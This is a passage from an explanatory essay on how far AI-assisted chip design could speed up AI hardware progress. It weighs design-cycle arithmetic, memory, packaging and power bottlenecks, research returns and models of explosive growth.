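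AI is unlikely to speed up every part of design equally. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that writing RTL code and checking its function can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year design cycle. If AI made 13 months of this work ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the design would take 12.3 months instead of 24. With Jalapeño's 13 months after tape-out included, the whole project would fall from 37 months to about 25, making it about 1.5 times as fast.

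### Overlapping projects

Amdahl's law applies to the time needed to develop one chip, but companies work on several generations at once. In August 2026, before the first Jalapeño chips had entered service, OpenAI described the second generation as "deep in development" and the third as taking shape. A company with enough design teams could release a chip every year even if each one took three years to develop.

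Getting each chip generation sooner has a different effect from releasing generations more often. If chip efficiency grows by 35% a year, getting every generation nine months sooner makes the chips available at any given time about 25% more efficient (1.35^0.75), but this is a one-off gain and growth continues at 35% a year. If a company instead releases a generation every year rather than every two, with the same improvement each time, efficiency grows by 82% a year, and the gain over the original schedule increases for as long as the company can maintain that pace.

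Each generation would probably improve by less if releases came twice as often. Factories introduce new processes on their own schedule, so extra releases between new processes would have to rely on better designs. If the design of two chips overlaps, engineers also have to commit to much of the second chip before they have measurements from the first.

Learning from finished chips also limits how fast the feedback loop can run. A company cannot train a model on a new accelerator until the accelerator exists, and Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more. For a training chip with Jalapeño's schedule, the loop from initial design to a trained model would take at least 25 months (9 + 13 + 3). Instant design would cut it to 16. Better AI models can start helping with design long before a loop finishes if they run on older hardware, so the industry does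 not have to wait for each one.

### Specialised chips and fewer respins

Lower design costs would make specialized chips worthwhile for narrower uses. In a hypothetical example, each specialized chip saves its owner $1,000 compared with a general-purpose accelerator. If engineering costs $100 million and a first manufacturing run costs $10 million, the owner has to use 110,000 chips to recover the money. If AI cut the engineering cost to $10 million, 20,000 chips would be enough.

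Faster design and specialisation also help each other. Huxiu notes that companies have to predict AI workloads years in advance, and AI models sometimes change before a chip is ready. A wrong prediction does more damage to a specialised chip than to a general one, so a shorter wait makes specialised chips a safer investment.

The manufacturing run remains a fixed cost even if design becomes free. According to Huxiu, a respin costs more than $10 million and takes several months. In the example, the owner would still need 10,000 chips to break even if engineering were free. A company that expects to use only a few hundred would do better to buy a general accelerator.

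Better verification could save more calendar time than faster RTL writing. If a respin added six months, avoiding it would save as much time as cutting Jalapeño's design time from nine months to three. The saving would be smaller if the company had planned a second version anyway.

AI could also shorten the 13 months after tape-out. Cutting them by a quarter would save a little over three months, and combining this with instant design would raise the maximum speed-up from 1.7 to about 2.3. Faster lithography calculations would save only days or weeks of those three months, while faster programming of the new chip could save more.

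### Memory, packaging and power

Manufacturing takes months even when a design is perfect. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, leave fabrication about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. These lags are typical for chips already in production, and a new design also needs time for testing and corrections.

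The number of chips that suppliers can make is a larger constraint. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. HBM is fast memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. TSMC eased the packaging shortage by expanding its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.

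Memory then became the main bottleneck. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, with all three major suppliers effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The four chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

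Better logic design does little to reduce these costs directly. By late 2025, memory made up 63% of component spending, compared with 13% to 14% for logic dies, according to Epoch AI. If AI shrank the whole logic die by 10% and its cost fell in proportion, a chip's components would cost only about 1.4% less. An architecture that gets more work out of each memory stack would be worth far more.

Epoch AI expects factory capacity for advanced logic chips to become a more serious constraint as AI chips move to 3 nm processes. Jalapeño and Rubin both use TSMC's 3 nm technology and the newest generation of HBM. A successful new design partly competes with existing ones for the same supplies, so more designs would not by themselves increase the number of chips produced.

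Electricity limits how many chips a company can use. Shan and colleagues report that power, rather than money or floor space, currently limits OpenAI's data centres, and that grid connections often take longer to complete than the buildings. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips between late 2026 and the end of 2029, or about 3 gigawatts a year. Finishing a chip design nine months early adds little computing power if the electricity to run the chips is not ready.

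But a power shortage also makes efficient designs more valuable, even as it reduces the benefit of finishing a chip early. A chip that does 25% more work per watt, like the revised Jalapeño, lets a data center do more work without waiting for a new grid connection.

### Returns to hardware research

Forecasts of the feedback loop also depend on how quickly improvements become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

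This finding shows strong diminishing returns, yet it can also support the feedback argument. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about 4.2 times (2^4.2 is about 18). Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. In growth models, this ratio is the return to research effort, r:

r = doublings of the technology ÷ doublings of research effort.

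If AI does all the research and doubling computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, progress slows when r is below 1, because each improvement adds too few researchers to offset the growing difficulty of research. Progress continues at the same rate when r is exactly 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI software. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, software progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

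Transistor density improves mainly through manufacturing research, so its much more favourable value of about 5 is only weak evidence about the effects of faster circuit design. Bloom and colleagues also measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so their measure includes spending on laboratories, machines and test wafers. A company that doubles its number of AI researchers does not automatically double its laboratories. The historical ratio may also fall as transistors approach the size of a few atoms.

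Adding AI researchers has another limit. Epoch AI argues that more researchers speed up progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them in parallel and combine the results. In chip design, a hundred agents can test a hundred versions of a circuit, but each may still have to wait days for a layout. If design speed grew with the square root of the number of agents, a hundred times as many agents would make design ten times as fast. On Jalapeño's schedule, that would make the whole project only 1.6 times as fast.

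### Why the forecasts differ

The most optimistic models combine several feedback loops. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), advances in one field also make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. The model develops the idea of separate but connected loops from Forethought, where Davidson works. Its central result is that growth keeps accelerating if the combined loops are stronger than diminishing returns.

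In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity (infinite growth in finite time) within six years. No real economy can do this, so the result is better read as a sign of very rapid growth than as a forecast of when it would happen. Six years also leaves time for only about three consecutive projects of Jalapeño's length, or five and a half if design were instant. Most of the early acceleration would therefore have to come from software or better use of existing hardware.

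A framework from Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, clarifies the reasons for caution. The benefit of AI in any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The first two factors play the same roles as p and s in Amdahl's law. The third depends on whether researchers can replace a slow task with a fast one. For example, faster computing saves months if an accurate simulation can replace a test chip, but a team that still needs the test chip has to wait for the factory to make it.

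Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks need not stop explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI can automate physical work, such as developing processes, installing machines and building power supplies. Forecasters who expect AI to stay mostly confined to software will predict a much smaller effect on hardware than those who expect capable robots within a few years.

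Forecasts also differ in how much computing they assume software research needs, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, a sudden AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. Hardware supply would then matter much more. If small experiments can predict the results of large ones, software could advance quickly on the chips companies already have.

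Hardware growth also depends on investment. Epoch AI has built an economic model called GATE, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more AI hardware and research. In some of its scenarios, the economy reinvests more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI. Spending on that scale could pay for many new factories and power plants, but they would still take time to build. The forecasts with the fastest hardware growth therefore depend more on how quickly people or machines can build these facilities than on whether the next chip takes one month or nine months to design.
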